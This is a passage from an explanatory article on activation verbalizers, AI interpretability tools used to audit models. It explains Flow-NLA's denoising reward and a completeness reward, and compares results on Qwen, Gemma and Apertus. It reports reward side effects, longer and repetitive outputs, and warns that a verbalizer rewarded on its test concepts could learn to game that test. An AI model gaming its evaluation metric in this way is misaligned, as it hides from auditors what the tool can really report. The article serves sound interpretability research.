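3. The reconstructor receives the noisy activation, the noise level and one explanation, and estimates the noise. Subtracting the noise would recover x.
4. The method repeats this at many noise levels and adds up the squared errors. The explanation's reward is minus half the total.
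5. Training makes the explanations with higher rewards more likely, and trains the reconstructor on the same examples.

In the four-direction example, suppose the true activation is east, (1, 0). After rescaling, the noisy copy is (0.55, 0.5), and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 in each direction. East and north are both close to this point, so the best estimate without an explanation is about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The word "horizontal" rules out north. West is still possible but far from the noisy copy, so the best estimate moves to about (0.91, 0) and the squared error drops to 0.01. Over all noise levels, the score for "horizontal" is about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which equals the one bit of information the word contains.

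Medium noise levels matter most, because the reconstructor can recover the activation without the explanation when there is very little noise, and it again makes a single guess when its input is all noise.

Lek and colleagues trained an ordinary NLA and a Flow-NLA for each of three models. Each cell gives the ordinary NLA's result first:

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B | Apertus-v1.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
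| Assertion risk (%) | 83.7 → 71.9 | 77.8 → 60.8 | 81.3 → 72.8 |
| Tokens in unsupported or contradicted claims (%) | 68.3 → 54.7 | 44.2 → 33.8 | 41.5 → 38.9 |
| Writing defects per explanation | 1.63 → 0.99 | 1.38 → 0.89 | 1.50 → 0.75 |
| Picking the real continuation (%) | 97.6 → 96.6 | 96.2 → 96.2 | 96.0 → 95.4 |
| Predicting the response type (F1, %) | 74.9 → 72.9 | 82.4 → 84.8 | 73.6 → 69.6 |

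For the last row, a judge used the explanation to predict whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. Flow-NLA did slightly worse on two models and slightly better on one, but with only 248 conversations these differences could be noise.

The fall in assertion risk is encouraging because the reward never compared claims with the source text. Training didn't directly reward Flow-NLA for copying the text or hedging to score well with a judge, so assertion risk remained an independent check. It's less clear why the method helped. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it can still reward unsupported wording, and that they can't attribute the whole effect to the new reward because the runs differed in other ways. They considered adding supervision from the source text, but this would bias explanations away from information that only the activation contains. The drop in steering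 sensitivity that Bazzani and Mossing found may be an example of that bias.

### Rewarding completeness

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* counters the incentive to say less by rewarding completeness too. The reward for its reconstructed source texts is a weighted average of three scores:

- whether another model can answer a question about the gist from the reconstruction
- whether it can answer a question about a detail
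- the F1 score for names and numbers, which counts both invented and missing ones

If a text contains five names and the reconstruction mentions only one of them, correctly, the string-match score is a perfect 1, but F1 is 0.33.

Five rounds of training on this reward raised the 4-billion-parameter version's overall score from 0.411 to 0.638. A LatentQA reader with 24 billion parameters scored 0.516. Scores for gist and detail both rose, so the improvement didn't come from replacing details with vague statements.

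The reward had side effects that none of its three parts measured. The average output grew from 28 to 49 words, and the share of outputs made up largely of repeated phrases rose from 0.5% to 30%. The language model Qwen3-32B provided the question-answering rewards and also did the final scoring, so some of the gain may be specific to that judge. A separate test with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge is more convincing. On clinical summaries, a kind of text outside the training data, the new method invented patient names far less often than did readers trained to answer questions.

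This reward suits a tool for recovering text, because a perfect copy of the source would get the highest score. But that copy would be useless to an auditor who already has the transcript, so completeness has to include facts that the transcript doesn't contain, such as a secret word or an added concept.

Any such test also has to stay out of the reward. Bazzani and Mossing detected the damage to steering sensitivity because they measured it without training on it. If they had rewarded mentions of their 58 concepts, the verbalizer might have learned to mention those concepts more often, and the test would have revealed much less about whether it could report new concepts.
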